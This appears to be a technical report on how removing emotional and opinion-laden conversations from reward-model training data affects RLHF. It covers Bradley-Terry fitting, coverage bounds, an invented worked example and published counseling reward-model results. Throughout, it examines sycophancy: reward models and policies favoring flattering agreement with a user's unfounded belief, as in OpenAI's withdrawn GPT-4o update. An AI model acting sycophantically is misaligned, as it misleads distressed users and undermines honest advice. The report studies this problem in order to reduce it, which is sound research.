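# Reward models and the conversations removed from their training data

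## How reward models are trained and why some conversations are left out

A reward model scores responses in a conversation. Developers of AI assistants train it on people's judgments of earlier responses, then use its scores to train the policy, the language model that writes the responses. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Some of the judgments come from conversations about a user's distress or convictions, where people may prefer a reply that agrees with them to one that is right. A developer can delete those conversations before training, but the reward model may still have to score similar ones later without having learned from any.

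Suppose a user writes, hurt and certain, that a close friend has betrayed them by going to a party without mentioning it and not answering a message for two days. A blunt correction would say that none of this shows a betrayal. A warm correction would say that being left out hurts, then point out that a party and a slow answer have many explanations, and suggest asking the friend. A warm endorsement would be just as kind but would agree that the friend has betrayed the user.

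### From comparisons to a score

Reward models usually learn from preference pairs, which are two responses to the same prompt with a label for the one that a paid annotator or the user preferred. In *Lecture 8* of his course on this kind of training, Lambert collects the feedback interfaces in use, from two ChatGPT answers side by side to a bare thumbs up or down. If an annotator picks a warm endorsement over a blunt correction, the label doesn't show whether they preferred its tone or its agreement with the user. To separate the two, the warm endorsement has to be compared with a warm correction, which holds tone fixed.

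To turn labels into scores, developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It ties the probability that a person prefers response y1 to response y2, given the prompt x, to the difference between their scores r:

P(y1 preferred to y2) = σ(r(x, y1) − r(x, y2))

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%. Conversely, if 73% of annotators prefer the warm endorsement to the warm correction, the best-fitting scores put the endorsement one point ahead. The reward gap is the agreeing response's score minus the correcting response's score, averaged over many prompts.

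*Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes the training of Meta's reward models in unusual detail. Meta started from a chat model and replaced its output layer with one that produces a single number. For each pair of responses, they computed the loss −log σ(r(x, y_chosen) − r(x, y_rejected)), with an added margin for strong preferences, and adjusted the model to reduce it. The loss depends only on differences between responses to the same prompt, so a prompt that appears in no pair contributes nothing. If the pairs include no quarrels between friends, the reward model will still produce a score for one, but that score will come from what the model learned elsewhere and won't be constrained by human judgments of such quarrels.

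User feedback often covers a single response instead of comparing two. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model for Meta's assistant to predict whether a response would receive a heart-shaped "Love" reaction. Users gave this reaction to about 0.1% of messages, and the team raised the share to 10% in a training set of one million examples. No user in that data had to choose between a warm correction and a warm endorsement, so the model had to learn what people like from the reactions of different users in different conversations.

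The policy then writes several responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. Touvron and colleagues at first took the best-scoring of several samples for each prompt and trained the policy to imitate it. They later added proximal policy optimization, an algorithm that draws fresh samples from the policy as it changes. The highest-scoring sample is picked however small its lead, so a modest preference among raters can become something the policy does almost every time.

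### Sycophancy and the conversations at issue

Sycophancy is endorsing a user's view or feeling, or flattering the user, at the expense of accuracy or sound judgment. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) defines it as inappropriate agreement, so its grader judges the user's claim as well as the response. A claim can be valid, partially valid, invalid, unsupported, contested, religious or value-based, or unverifiable. Strongly challenging a valid claim counts as a separate error. In the message about the friend, the hurt is a personal experience that nobody can check, and a good reply can acknowledge it. The betrayal is an inference that the evidence does not support. The warm correction separates the two claims, while the warm endorsement accepts both.

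A conversation is emotionally sensitive if the user discloses distress, a personal conflict or a vulnerable state, and belief-laden if the user states or implies a political, moral, religious or factual conviction. Many conversations fit both definitions.

The main reason to leave some conversations out is that their ratings may train the reward model to favor sycophancy. A user who is sure they have been betrayed is badly placed to judge a reply that disputes it, but they may still be the one rating it. The strength of this bias depends a good deal on who does the rating. The problem became widely known in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it flattered users. Another reason is privacy, since people tell assistants things about their health, marriages and faith that they would not want in a training set or shown to an annotator.

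Raters also disagree about such conversations, and the Bradley-Terry model represents disagreement poorly. If half of the raters strongly favor one reply to a question about abortion and half strongly favor the other, the best-fitting scores are equal, as they would be if every rater were indifferent. Lambert lists as an open question whether disagreement among raters is noise or signal, and a developer who treats it as noise has a reason to drop the pair.

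These reasons call for different deletions. Protecting privacy requires removing the whole conversation, whatever its label. The concern about sycophancy applies only to labels that reward unwarranted agreement. A pair in which an upset user preferred a response that corrected them warmly would be among the most valuable in the dataset.

### Keeping, removing, reducing, relabeling

A developer who has such ratings can keep them, remove the conversations, reduce their weight or relabel them. These options are easiest to compare if each pair's loss has a weight. The weight is 1 for pairs the developer keeps, 0 for pairs they remove, and between 0 and 1 for pairs they count less. Relabeling keeps the weight at 1 but changes the judgment, so that the warm correction becomes the chosen response.

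Reducing a prompt's weight does not by itself change the scores that fit it best. If 73% of raters prefer the warm endorsement, those scores put it one point ahead whether the weight is 1 or 0.1, because the weight multiplies the labels on both sides equally. The reduction has an effect only because the same parameters produce the scores for every conversation, and the other pairs now have more influence on those parameters. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend a more selective change. They would audit the data by the validity and content of users' claims, and by how open the user seems to disagreement, then reweight it so that the pressure to agree is not concentrated where users need correcting.

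Developers can also apply a weight one step later, to the reward itself. Han and colleagues combined their Love score with scores for helpfulness and safety, and tested Love weights of 0.1 and 0.3. In live tests with at least a million prompts per version, the lower weight raised Love reactions by 9.7% and reduced the helpfulness score by 4%, while the higher weight raised Love reactions by 28% and reduced the helpfulness score by 16%. This method is imprecise for the problem at hand because the weight is the same whether the user is asking about a friend or a recipe.

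Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested relabeling on a small scale in *WildReward*. They trained reward models on WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and noticed that users sometimes react badly when the assistant correctly refuses a sensitive request. They had a language model check the negative reactions, and it corrected about 572 labels in a dataset of some 186,000. With the corrections, the smaller of their reward models ranked a justified refusal first in 90.4% of test pairs, against 28.5% without them. But its accuracy on harmless requests, where the helpful answer should win, fell from 97.0% to 72.0%. Changing about 0.3% of the labels was therefore enough to shift both scores substantially. The experiment compared corrected labels with uncorrected ones but did not test deletion. Judging whether a refusal was justified is also probably easier than judging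 whether a friend has been disloyal.

### Where a gap in the data matters

A reward model gets no direct training on the conversations removed from its data, but the remaining pairs still shape how it scores them. It may carry over a preference for accuracy from factual questions, or a preference for cheerfulness from small talk.

Deleting conversations from the reward model's training data affects the policy, for better or worse, when developers train the policy on similar prompts. The policy then learns from scores the reward model gives to conversations unlike those it was trained on (they are "out of distribution"). Han and colleagues found it important to use prompts from the reward model's own domain. Touvron and colleagues describe a related problem with responses. As the policy improves, it writes answers unlike those in the older comparisons, and the reward model's accuracy can fall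 quickly. They therefore gathered new comparisons, using the latest versions of the policy, before each new round of training. A developer can avoid scoring these unfamiliar conversations by deleting them from the policy's prompts too. The policy then gets no reward for its answers to the user with the silent friend, and how it responds to that user depends on the rest of its training.

After release, users can bring up anything, including the kinds of conversation that were filtered out of the training data. A developer may then use a reward model to choose among candidate answers, monitor conversations or compare versions of the assistant. Han and colleagues averaged their Love score over a fixed set of 10,000 prompts for each of ten versions, and the averages correlated at 0.95 with the change in Love reactions in live tests. They propose using the score, alongside other checks, to block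 releases that would do worse. A reward model trained without emotional conversations would still score the emotional prompts in such a set, and the average would not show which scores were not based on relevant training data.

### Filters that developers document

In an early example, Touvron and colleagues left out of the Llama 2 safety data every pair in which annotators had chosen an unsafe response over a safe one, because they believed people would also prefer the safer response. In the remaining pairs, only the chosen response was safe in 18%, both responses were safe in 47%, and both were unsafe in 35%. This filter removes labels that the developer considers wrong but keeps other conversations on the same topic. A similar filter for sycophancy would drop the pairs in which a rater chose an unfounded endorsement over a correction. The training data would still include quarrels between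 friends, but every remaining pair of an endorsement and a correction would favor the correction, as if the raters had been unanimous.

*The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) trained a policy on WildChat conversations filtered by form and quality. It excluded conversations in languages other than English, prompts for the image generator Midjourney and conversations of more than ten turns. It also excluded users with fewer than three or more than 100 conversations and users without meaningful feedback. None of the criteria concern emotion or opinion, but the ten-turn limit could still remove a larger share of emotional conversations than of other conversations if emotional ones run longer.

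Users seldom react warmly to a refusal, so Han and colleagues' Love model sometimes penalized valid refusals. The team used a safety classifier to remove the misleading examples from the training data but saw only marginal improvement. They went back to data without major filtering and relied on a separate safety reward to limit the bias.

None of these filters targets emotional or opinionated conversations, and a wider search found none that does. In *Decoding Alignment*, Chalkidis (2025) checked the public documentation of GPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama, Gemma and Qwen to see whether each developer filters its preference data. The filters he found remove personal information, duplicates, overlong prompts, ties, weak preferences and pairs of similar responses. This is fairly weak evidence about what companies do in private. Chalkidis calls data filtering "very under-specified", found nothing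 on it for Gemini, Gemma or Qwen, and got most of his detail from the documentation of early models. Still, removing these conversations to prevent sycophancy has been proposed, but there is no public record of a developer doing it.

The closest documented exclusions cover health data and are meant to protect privacy. *The health AI agent rush* (2026), from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, counts five consumer products that promise not to train on health data. OpenAI has since narrowed its promise. *Introducing ChatGPT Health*, from January 2026, ruled out training OpenAI's foundation models on conversations in the product's health section. In early November, the help page *Health in ChatGPT* (2026) still ruled out training on any conversation that used connected medical records. OpenAI's *Health Privacy Notice* of November 19 protects the synced records themselves but allows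 training on conversations that refer to them, depending on the user's settings. The stated purpose is to make ChatGPT a more capable health assistant, which resembles the general argument against filtering, that a model needs to learn from the conversations it will have to handle.

In China, a similar exclusion has a legal basis. Interim measures on humanlike AI services took effect on July 15, 2026 (Duball, *China's regulation on AI companions takes force*). According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), the draft required each user's separate consent before a provider could train on their interactions. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, describes the final text as a prohibition, while other summaries include an exception for consent. Either way, a companion service could lose much of its feedback on emotional conversations, which are its main purpose.

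Some developers select for the conversations that an anti-sycophancy filter would delete. *Echo-N1* (2025) used a classifier to pick out the dialogues that most needed an empathetic response from a large human-annotated set, then used them to generate training data for an empathetic reward model. A similar classifier could mark conversations for removal, so technical difficulty is probably not why developers haven't tried it.

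## What theory predicts for a reward model with no data on a topic

When a kind of conversation is removed from a reward model's training data, the model's scores for it depend on what it has in common with the conversations that remain. Theorists usually study this in a simplified reward model whose score is a weighted sum of features. In that model, they can work out which judgments the training data determine and which they don't.

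### How much of a score the data settle

The simplified reward is

r(x, y) = θ·φ(x, y)

Here φ(x, y) is a list of numbers describing response y to prompt x, and θ is a list of weights, one for each number. In a real reward model, φ corresponds roughly to the internal representation that reaches the output layer, and θ to the output layer. The Bradley-Terry loss uses only differences between scores, so a preference pair gives information only about θ·v, where v = φ(x, y1) − φ(x, y2) is the contrast between the two responses.

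Training changes θ a little for each pair. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, derived how one such step moves the score of a response outside the training data. If the features stay fixed, the change is

Δr(new) = η · g · φ(new)·[φ(chosen) − φ(rejected)]

where η is the learning rate and g is a number between 0 and 1 that is larger when the model currently ranks the pair wrongly. The new response gains if its features are closer to those of the chosen response than to those of the rejected one. Now take two new responses whose contrast is at right angles to every contrast in the training data. No training step changes the difference between their scores, so it stays wherever the starting weights put it. Regularization, a penalty on large weights, can only shrink that difference toward a tie.

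A preference can also carry over completely. In one experiment, Razin and colleagues used prompts that ask a language model whether it agrees with a statement. They wrote four agreeing and four disagreeing replies and always labeled the agreeing one as chosen. The resulting reward models ranked the agreeing reply higher in every test pair, including pairs with new statements and reworded replies. Similarly, a preference for agreement learned from one part of the training data could affect how a reward model scores replies about a quarrel between friends, provided the base model represents agreement similarly in both contexts.

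Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, put a limit on the error. Let θ* be the true weights, θ̂ the fitted ones, and Σ the average of vvᵀ over the n training pairs, which is the covariance of the feature differences. Their main lemma, together with the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, implies that with probability at least 1 − δ,

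|θ̂·v − θ*·v| ≤ C · √((d + log(1/δ))/(γ²n) + λB²) · √(vᵀ(Σ + λI)⁻¹v)

Here d is the number of features, B is a cap on the size of the weights, λ is a small regularization constant, and C and γ do not depend on n. The first square root is the same for every contrast. The second, which measures coverage, is small if the data often contain contrasts like v and large if they rarely do. When the data cover every direction, λ can go to zero and the coverage term becomes √(vᵀΣ⁻¹v).

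A hundred times as much data cuts the bound by a factor of ten for a well-covered contrast. If the contrast is missing from the data, the coverage term is proportional to 1/√λ. Zhu and colleagues suggest making λ proportional to 1/n, which makes the coverage term grow by the same factor as the first term shrinks. The bound then stays near the largest error that the cap on the weights allows, however many comparisons of recipes or computer code the developer adds.

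*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) describes this kind of inequality as a standard tool in the field's recent theory. The inequality bounds only the worst case. It implies that the training judgments can't guarantee a correct score on a contrast they don't cover, but a reward model may still score it correctly because its starting point, including values carried over from the base model, happens to favor the right response.

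### An invented example

This example uses invented numbers and returns to the user who thinks a friend has betrayed them. Each reply has an accuracy a and a warmth w, written as (a, w). The blunt correction is (1, 0), the warm correction is (1, 1) and the warm endorsement is (0, 1).

To get from scores to behavior, a formula is needed for what the policy does with them. When training maximizes the reward minus a penalty for drifting from the starting policy, the best possible policy has a simple form, which Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, take as their starting point:

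π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β)

Here π_ref is the starting policy and β is the strength of the penalty. If β = 1 and the policy starts by giving each reply one third of the time, the new shares are proportional to e^r.

If the developer keeps the user ratings, the fitted reward in this example is r = −a + 2w, which reflects users who dislike correction and like warmth. The blunt correction scores −1, the warm correction 1 and the warm endorsement 2. Raising e to those powers gives 0.37, 2.72 and 7.39, which add up to 10.48. The warm endorsement's share is 7.39/10.48, or 70.5%. The same steps give the other rows.

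| What the developer does | Fitted reward | Blunt correction | Warm correction | Warm endorsement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the user ratings | −a + 2w | 3.5% | 25.9% | 70.5% |
| Filters, and the other data separate accuracy from warmth | 2a + 0.2w | 41.9% | 51.2% | 6.9% |
| Filters, and accuracy and warmth always occur together in the other data | 1.1a + 1.1w | 20.0% | 60.0% | 20.0% |
| Relabels | 2.5a + w | 25.4% | 69.0% | 5.7% |

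The two filtering rows have the same conversations removed, but the warm endorsement is almost three times as common in one as in the other. The difference comes from the remaining data on ordinary tasks, such as coding and factual questions. In the better case, some task pairs compare a curt, correct answer with a friendly, wrong one, and people chose the correct one. In the worse case, every task pair compares an answer that is both accurate and warm, (1, 1), with one that is neither, (0, 0). Those labels determine only the sum of the weights on accuracy (a) and warmth (w), which is 2.2, so the rewards 2a + 0.2w and 1.1a + 1.1w fit them equally well.

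Training from weights of zero splits the 2.2 equally between accuracy and warmth, because each step raises both weights by the same amount. If the weights had started at −0.9 for accuracy and 0.9 for warmth, training would have ended at 0.2a + 2w, and the warm endorsement's share would have been 41.9%. A test set drawn from the same tasks could not reveal the problem, because all of these reward models rank its pairs identically. The coverage term does reveal it. With λ = 0.01, the term is 1.0 for the contrast in the task data and 7.1 for the contrast between the warm correction and the warm endorsement.

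Filtering does better than keeping the ratings in both rows, but only because the task data reward accuracy to some extent and the user ratings penalize it. Filtering also has a drawback not shown in the last column: in the better case, the policy gives the blunt correction 41.9% of the time. This is because warmth matters little to someone debugging code, and the developer has deleted the evidence that it matters to someone who is hurt. Relabeling keeps that evidence, so the policy gives the warm correction 69.0% of the time if the new labels are right.

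The drift penalty affects the size of all these differences. Halving β to 0.5 would raise the warm endorsement's share under the kept ratings from 70.5% to 87.9%. In the third row, it would lower that share from 20.0% to 9.1%, because the warm correction has the highest reward there and a weaker penalty favors the reply with the highest reward.

### Missing prompts and missing contrasts

The harm in the example came from a contrast missing from the remaining data, not from the topic of the deleted conversations. The example's features did not distinguish accuracy about a friendship from accuracy about code, but a real base model's features might. If the model represents correcting a hurt person differently from correcting a bug, accuracy in emotional conversations has its own direction, and deleting every such prompt leaves no data along that direction. If it represents the two alike, deleting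 the prompts does little harm to the ranking.

A developer can keep every emotional prompt and still have almost no data on whether a warm correction is better than a warm endorsement. This can happen when the policy that wrote the responses was already sycophantic, so both replies in nearly every pair endorse the user and differ only in length or tone. Adding more pairs of this kind would not teach the reward model which to prefer.

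*Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) treats this as a problem of causal inference. A reward model can learn the separate effects of two qualities, such as accuracy and warmth, only if its training data contain responses that combine them in different ways. The paper calls this condition latent positivity. If some combinations never occur, the data give no basis for generalizing to them. The paper's examples and experiments show ways that simple reward models fail when assumptions of this kind do not hold.

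Zhu and colleagues point out that a developer choosing what to compare next should look for the pair with the largest coverage term. A developer who has filtered out emotional conversations could, for example, commission comparisons of warm corrections and warm endorsements on neutral subjects, such as a user's mistaken belief about a train timetable. This would supply the missing contrast without bringing back the filtered conversations. Whether it would help with a real reward model depends on how much the base model's representation of a correction changes with the subject.

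### Deleting by prompt and deleting by rating

If a developer deletes conversations based only on their prompts, the remaining prompts keep the same mix of labels as before. The reward model loses coverage of the deleted prompts, but its fit on remaining topics, such as recipes and code, does not become biased. Deleting conversations based on the rating or the response also biases the remaining data.

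The size of that change is easy to calculate. Suppose again that 73% of raters prefer the warm endorsement to the warm correction, which puts the endorsement one point ahead. If the developer keeps all the labels that favor the correction but deletes a share q of those that favor the endorsement, the endorsement's lead becomes

1 + ln(1 − q)

Deleting half of those labels reduces the lead to 0.3 points. Deleting 63% produces a tie, and deleting 90% puts the correction 1.3 points ahead. The developer in effect chooses which response scores higher by choosing how many labels to delete. That may be justified if the deleted labels were wrong, but the result no longer estimates what raters prefer.

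The skew can also affect qualities that the developer did not mean to change. Suppose each pair compares a warm endorsement with a blunt correction, and the developer deletes the pairs in which the endorsement won. In every remaining pair, the correction won. Each training step on these pairs raises the weight on accuracy and lowers the weight on warmth by the same amount. Because the same weights score all conversations, the reward model could score cold replies above warm ones even in conversations where nobody had complained about warmth.

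A filter that seems to select by topic can also have this effect. If a classifier recognizes emotional conversations partly from sympathetic language in the assistant's reply, the filter will delete more warm replies than blunt ones. The risk is greater with user feedback on single responses, because the developer can delete one reply and keep another to a nearly identical message.

Users do some of this selecting themselves, by reacting to some responses and not others. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) study reward models trained on implicit feedback such as clicks, copies and skips, and find that responses differ in how likely they are to draw any reaction. People readily copy a useful answer to a factual question but seldom copy anything from an open-ended chat, however much they liked it. A missing reaction can therefore indicate dislike in some kinds of conversation but not in others.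 *CausalRM*, a method from the same year, estimates the probability that a user will react to a given response and gives more weight to the reactions that were unlikely. This can correct for scarce feedback, but not for a topic the developer has removed completely, because no examples remain to reweight.

Deleting conversations based on their prompts can still change whose preferences the data represents if the people who write the prompts also rate the replies. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* identifies this as a source of confounding, because what users want from a response is related to what they ask. Removing every emotional conversation also removes most of the ratings by people who use an assistant for emotional support. The remaining labels are an unbiased record of the preferences of the remaining users, who may be mostly programmers and students.

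### Acting cautiously on uncertain scores

A developer could accept the gap in the data and lower the scores that are based on little data when training the policy, an approach theorists call pessimism. Zhu and colleagues constructed a problem with four possible responses in which choosing the response with the highest fitted score falls short of the best by at least 0.1 on average, no matter how many comparisons the data contain. They then subtracted a margin based on the coverage term from each score, which makes the shortfall shrink in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons.

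*Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) compares two ways to choose among options whose payoffs are known only from past samples. One method picks the option with the highest estimated payoff. An option with very few samples can look best by luck, so this method needs good data on every option to be safe ("all-policy coverage"). A pessimistic method lowers its estimates for poorly sampled options, so it needs good data only on an option worth choosing ("single-policy coverage").

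Zhu and colleagues' result implies that halving the shortfall takes four times as many comparisons. According to *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025), newer proofs for training with a drift penalty reduce this to twice as many but still assume single-policy coverage. Deleting a whole topic can break even this weaker assumption, because the data then contain no responses on the topic. Unless contrasts from other topics supply the missing information, the data give a fully pessimistic method no basis for moving the policy from its starting point. That outcome is reasonable if the starting policy already handles upset users well.

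Pessimism is also hard to put into practice. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) notes that it requires knowing the size of the estimation error and the coverage of every policy under consideration. Hahami and colleagues offer a simpler rule. If the uncertainty about a score has a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the policy should be trained on

μ − σ²/(2β)

In the third row of the invented example, the task data fix the warm correction's score at 2.2 because it is the sum of the two weights. The other two replies' scores each depend on a single weight, and the data don't determine either weight on its own. If each of these scores has a variance of 2, the rule lowers it from 1.1 to 0.1. The warm endorsement's share falls from 20.0% to 9.8%, and the warm correction's rises to 80.3%. Lowering uncertain scores works well here because the best reply happens to be the one whose score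 is certain.

The variance σ² is hard to estimate because an ordinary reward model outputs a single number with no measure of uncertainty. A common approach is to train several reward models and use their disagreement as the estimate. Hahami and colleagues calculate that with five models, the estimated variance is typically off by about 71%. They also cite evidence that such models can fail in the same ways. If all five come from one base model with the same bias toward endorsement, they may give nearly the same score even though no judgment in the training data supports it.

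### Measurements on unfamiliar data

Researchers have measured how reward models perform on data unlike their training data, mostly by changing the language, the source of the responses or the type of task. These results apply to preferences about emotional conversations only by analogy, and some are closer analogies than others.

LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023), in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, tested a small reward model trained on English text on choosing between summaries. They made the prompts, the summaries or both unfamiliar by translating them into French, Spanish and German. Accuracy was 72.3% on the original English, 70.3% with translated prompts, 65.7% with translated summaries and 64.4% with both translated. Calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, fell from 14.5% on the original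 English to 10.8% with translated prompts, but rose to 20.0% with translated summaries.

The small effect of unfamiliar prompts may not hold when a developer deletes conversations by prompt. LeVine and colleagues found that accuracy held up better than they expected even when they replaced the prompts with random words, which suggests that the model was scoring the summaries largely without using the prompts. This works if a good summary looks good whatever the source text. But whether an assistant should agree with a user depends on what the user has claimed, so a reward model that largely ignores the prompt cannot get it right. A change of topic may also change the standard of quality, which translation does not.

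When the team inserted, deleted or replaced words in the responses, a few changes reduced accuracy faster than confidence. With many changes, confidence fell too and calibration became excellent, so overconfidence was worst on responses that were only somewhat unfamiliar. Emotional conversations filtered out of the training data are probably only somewhat unfamiliar too, because they use ordinary language and resemble much of the data that remains. *reWordBench* (2025) confirms that small changes matter in newer models, including a leading reward model that reversed its preference when a few words changed. Training a reward model to give paraphrases similar scores reduced the problem, even for kinds of rewording not used in the training.

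The type of reward model also affects how well it handles unfamiliar data. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, compared explicit reward models, which have an output layer for the score, with the implicit ones that result from direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model, and the policy's own probabilities then serve as scores. The explicit models did better in 52% of the comparisons on familiar data and in more than 90% on unfamiliar data, where the implicit models' accuracy was 3% lower on average and 7% lower at worst.

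Razin and colleagues found that the type of shift affects whether explicit or implicit reward models are more accurate. They trained both kinds on general chat. The explicit models were more accurate on familiar data (75.2% versus 64.6%) and on paraphrased or translated responses (66.5% versus 60.2%), but the implicit models were more accurate on mathematics and code (72.0% versus 62.1%). The advantage that Lin and colleagues reported for explicit models may therefore not extend to a deleted topic.

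Razin and colleagues also trained models on mathematics alone. The explicit reward models reached 97.1% accuracy on new mathematical problems but only 50.5% on chat and code, about the 50% expected from guessing. This is a harsher test than filtering, which removes only a slice of a broad dataset, so a filtered reward model should usually do better than chance on the removed topic. But the result shows that high accuracy on the remaining data is not evidence of accuracy on the deleted part.

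Broader training data may not help a reward model much on a topic missing from that data. *Divergent Paths* (2026) tests a model that scores the work of AI agents to predict whether they will succeed. It measures accuracy by the area under the ROC curve, the probability that a success gets a higher score than a failure. A scorer trained on the work of one agent model reached 0.795 on the work of a new one. Training on two raised this to 0.835, close to the 0.86 it reached on familiar models. But on an unfamiliar set of tasks, the scorer did no better than an untrained version, no matter how many other sets of tasks it had trained on. Task success differs from human preference, but the test is similar to removing a topic from a reward model's training data, because it holds out a whole domain and keeps the others.

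*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) is one of two studies from 2026 that compare current reward models more broadly. Zhou and Li wrote four responses to each request in different styles, then rewrote the request so that only one of them suited it. For example, a request for a precise legal definition of armed robbery called for a terse, formal answer, and a request for help explaining it to teenagers called for a casual one. The best of 24 reward models chose correctly in 70.0% of pairs and picked the right response out of four 49.3% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Inferring from a message whether its author needs comfort, correction or both seems at least as hard as inferring a preferred style. Explicit models again did better than DPO models. In a comparison of two versions of the same 8-billion-parameter model, the explicit version chose correctly in 62.7% of pairs and the DPO version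 in 55.4%.

Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, looked for cases where reward models disagree most. They generated responses to 1,000 varied prompts. For every two of the ten reward models they tested, they selected the ten pairs of responses on which those models disagreed most, and asked Claude Sonnet 4 which response was better. The reward models agreed with this judge between 24.9% and 91.6% of the time. The range and order of these scores are more informative than their average, which is about 50% because the judge can agree with only one of two models that disagree. The model in last place, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, does well on the standard benchmark RewardBench 2 and came close to the top in Zhou and Li's test. A developer therefore can't infer from a reward model's rank on one set of unfamiliar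 prompts how well it will score another, and would have to test it on the kind of conversation they deleted.

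## Tests of reward models on counseling and emotional support

No one has published a test that removes emotional conversations from a reward model's training data and measures how much worse the model performs. The closest tests come from several teams that compared general reward models with ones trained on counseling data. General reward models are trained on few counseling sessions because privacy keeps most sessions out of public datasets.

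### Adding counseling data to a general reward model

*Preference Learning Unlocks LLMs' Psycho-Counseling Skills* (Zhang, Eack and Chen, 2025) introduces PsyCoPref, a dataset of counseling preferences. The team collected 26,483 messages from people seeking help, of which 292 concern conflicts with friends. For each message, four language models drawn at random from a pool of 20 replied as therapists. GPT-4o rated every reply from 1 to 5 on seven principles, which the team wrote with experts in social work and psychiatry. The principles are empathy, relevance to the client's situation, clarity, avoidance of harm, encouragement of self-exploration, support for the client's autonomy, and sensitivity to how ready the client is to change. A reply's overall score is the average of its seven ratings.

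Two replies became a training pair only if their overall scores differed by at least one point, which gave 34,329 pairs. For testing, the team set aside 3,291 messages, paired the best reply to each with the worst, and dropped pairs that differed by less than one point, which left 2,324. Two professional psychotherapists judged 200 pairs from the dataset and agreed on 174 of them. One matched GPT-4o's label on 184 pairs and the other on 170, an average of 88.5%.

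The team tested three existing reward models that ranked high on RewardBench, a standard general benchmark, and their accuracy on the test pairs varied widely. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 picked the better reply in 57.9% of pairs, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B did so in 69.2% and Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward in 87.3%. The team's own reward models, trained on PsyCoPref, reached 98.1% with 3 billion parameters and 97.8% with 8 billion.

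Those models differ in size and base model as well as in training data. To isolate the effect of the data, Zhang and colleagues trained the same two Llama models on HelpSteer2, a general preference dataset, with and without the counseling pairs. They also trained the 8B model on three mixtures of 10,000 pairs each.

| Base model | Training data | Accuracy on counseling pairs | Accuracy on RewardBench |
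|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | General only | 81.6% | 83.6% |
| 3B | General and counseling | 97.6% | 86.1% |
| 8B | General only | 81.7% | 86.6% |
| 8B | General and counseling | 97.5% | 87.2% |
| 8B | 10,000 general pairs | 85.5% | 88.8% |
| 8B | 5,000 pairs of each | 95.8% | 89.6% |
| 8B | 10,000 counseling pairs | 96.3% | 74.5% |

The reward models were wrong about 18% of the time without counseling data and about 2.5% of the time with it. In the runs with 10,000 pairs, replacing half of the general pairs with counseling pairs raised accuracy on counseling by ten points, which rules out the explanation that more data of any kind would have helped as much. The two general-only 8B runs differ by almost four points, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain.

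Adding the counseling pairs did not hurt performance on RewardBench and may have improved it slightly. The team concluded from individual cases that the model had become more sensitive to danger. For example, when the prompt asked how to remove a spouse's appendix at home, the model trained only on general data often scored the reply that complied higher, while the model trained with counseling data scored a firm, kind refusal higher.

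Training on replies ranked by the reward model also improved an 8B policy. After several rounds, GPT-4o rated the policy's replies above its own in 87.0% of cases, up from 29.3% before training. The rate fell to 77.0% when the policy had to match the length of GPT-4o's replies, so some of the advantage came from longer replies.

### How much of the gap is real

GPT-4o labeled the training and test pairs using the same principles, and the same pool of 20 models wrote the replies. A reward model could therefore score well by learning GPT-4o's preferences, or by recognizing the style of the models GPT-4o usually rates highly. The reward model agreed with GPT-4o about 98% of the time, compared with 88.5% for the therapists, so it must have learned to reproduce some judgments that therapists dispute.

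Suppose therapists would agree with the test labels 88.5% of the time, and that their disagreements are unrelated to the reward models' errors. By a rough calculation, the 8B model trained on general data would then match a therapist in about 74% of pairs and the one with counseling data in about 87%, narrowing the gap from 16 points to 12. But the gap could disappear if the general model tends to disagree with GPT-4o on the same pairs as the therapists do. The paper does not report both models' scores on the 200 pairs that the therapists judged, which would settle the question.

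The test pairs are also easy. Each one sets the best of four replies against the worst, and about 29% of the messages were dropped because even those two were too close. Replies from a single policy in training usually differ much less. *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports a test closer to those conditions. Strong language models replied to the same point in an emotional-support conversation, and the majority choice of three annotators decided which reply was preferred. The paper's system, which writes a scoring guide for each turn of a conversation, was trained on 2,800 human preferences of this kind. On 166 new pairs, it scored the preferred reply higher in 59.4% of cases, lower in 29.1% and the same in the rest. The two studies differ too much for a direct comparison, but relevant training data do not guarantee accuracy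 near 98% when the replies are close in quality.

HelpSteer2 is an imperfect substitute for a filtered dataset because Zhang and colleagues report no attempt to remove emotional prompts from it. A developer who deleted every such prompt might see a larger gap than they did. Even so, training on general data gave the models about two thirds of the improvement over guessing that counseling pairs gave. This fits the coverage argument that a preference carries over when the remaining data contain similar contrasts. Relevant, clear and considerate answers probably look much the same whether the conversation is about grief or tax.

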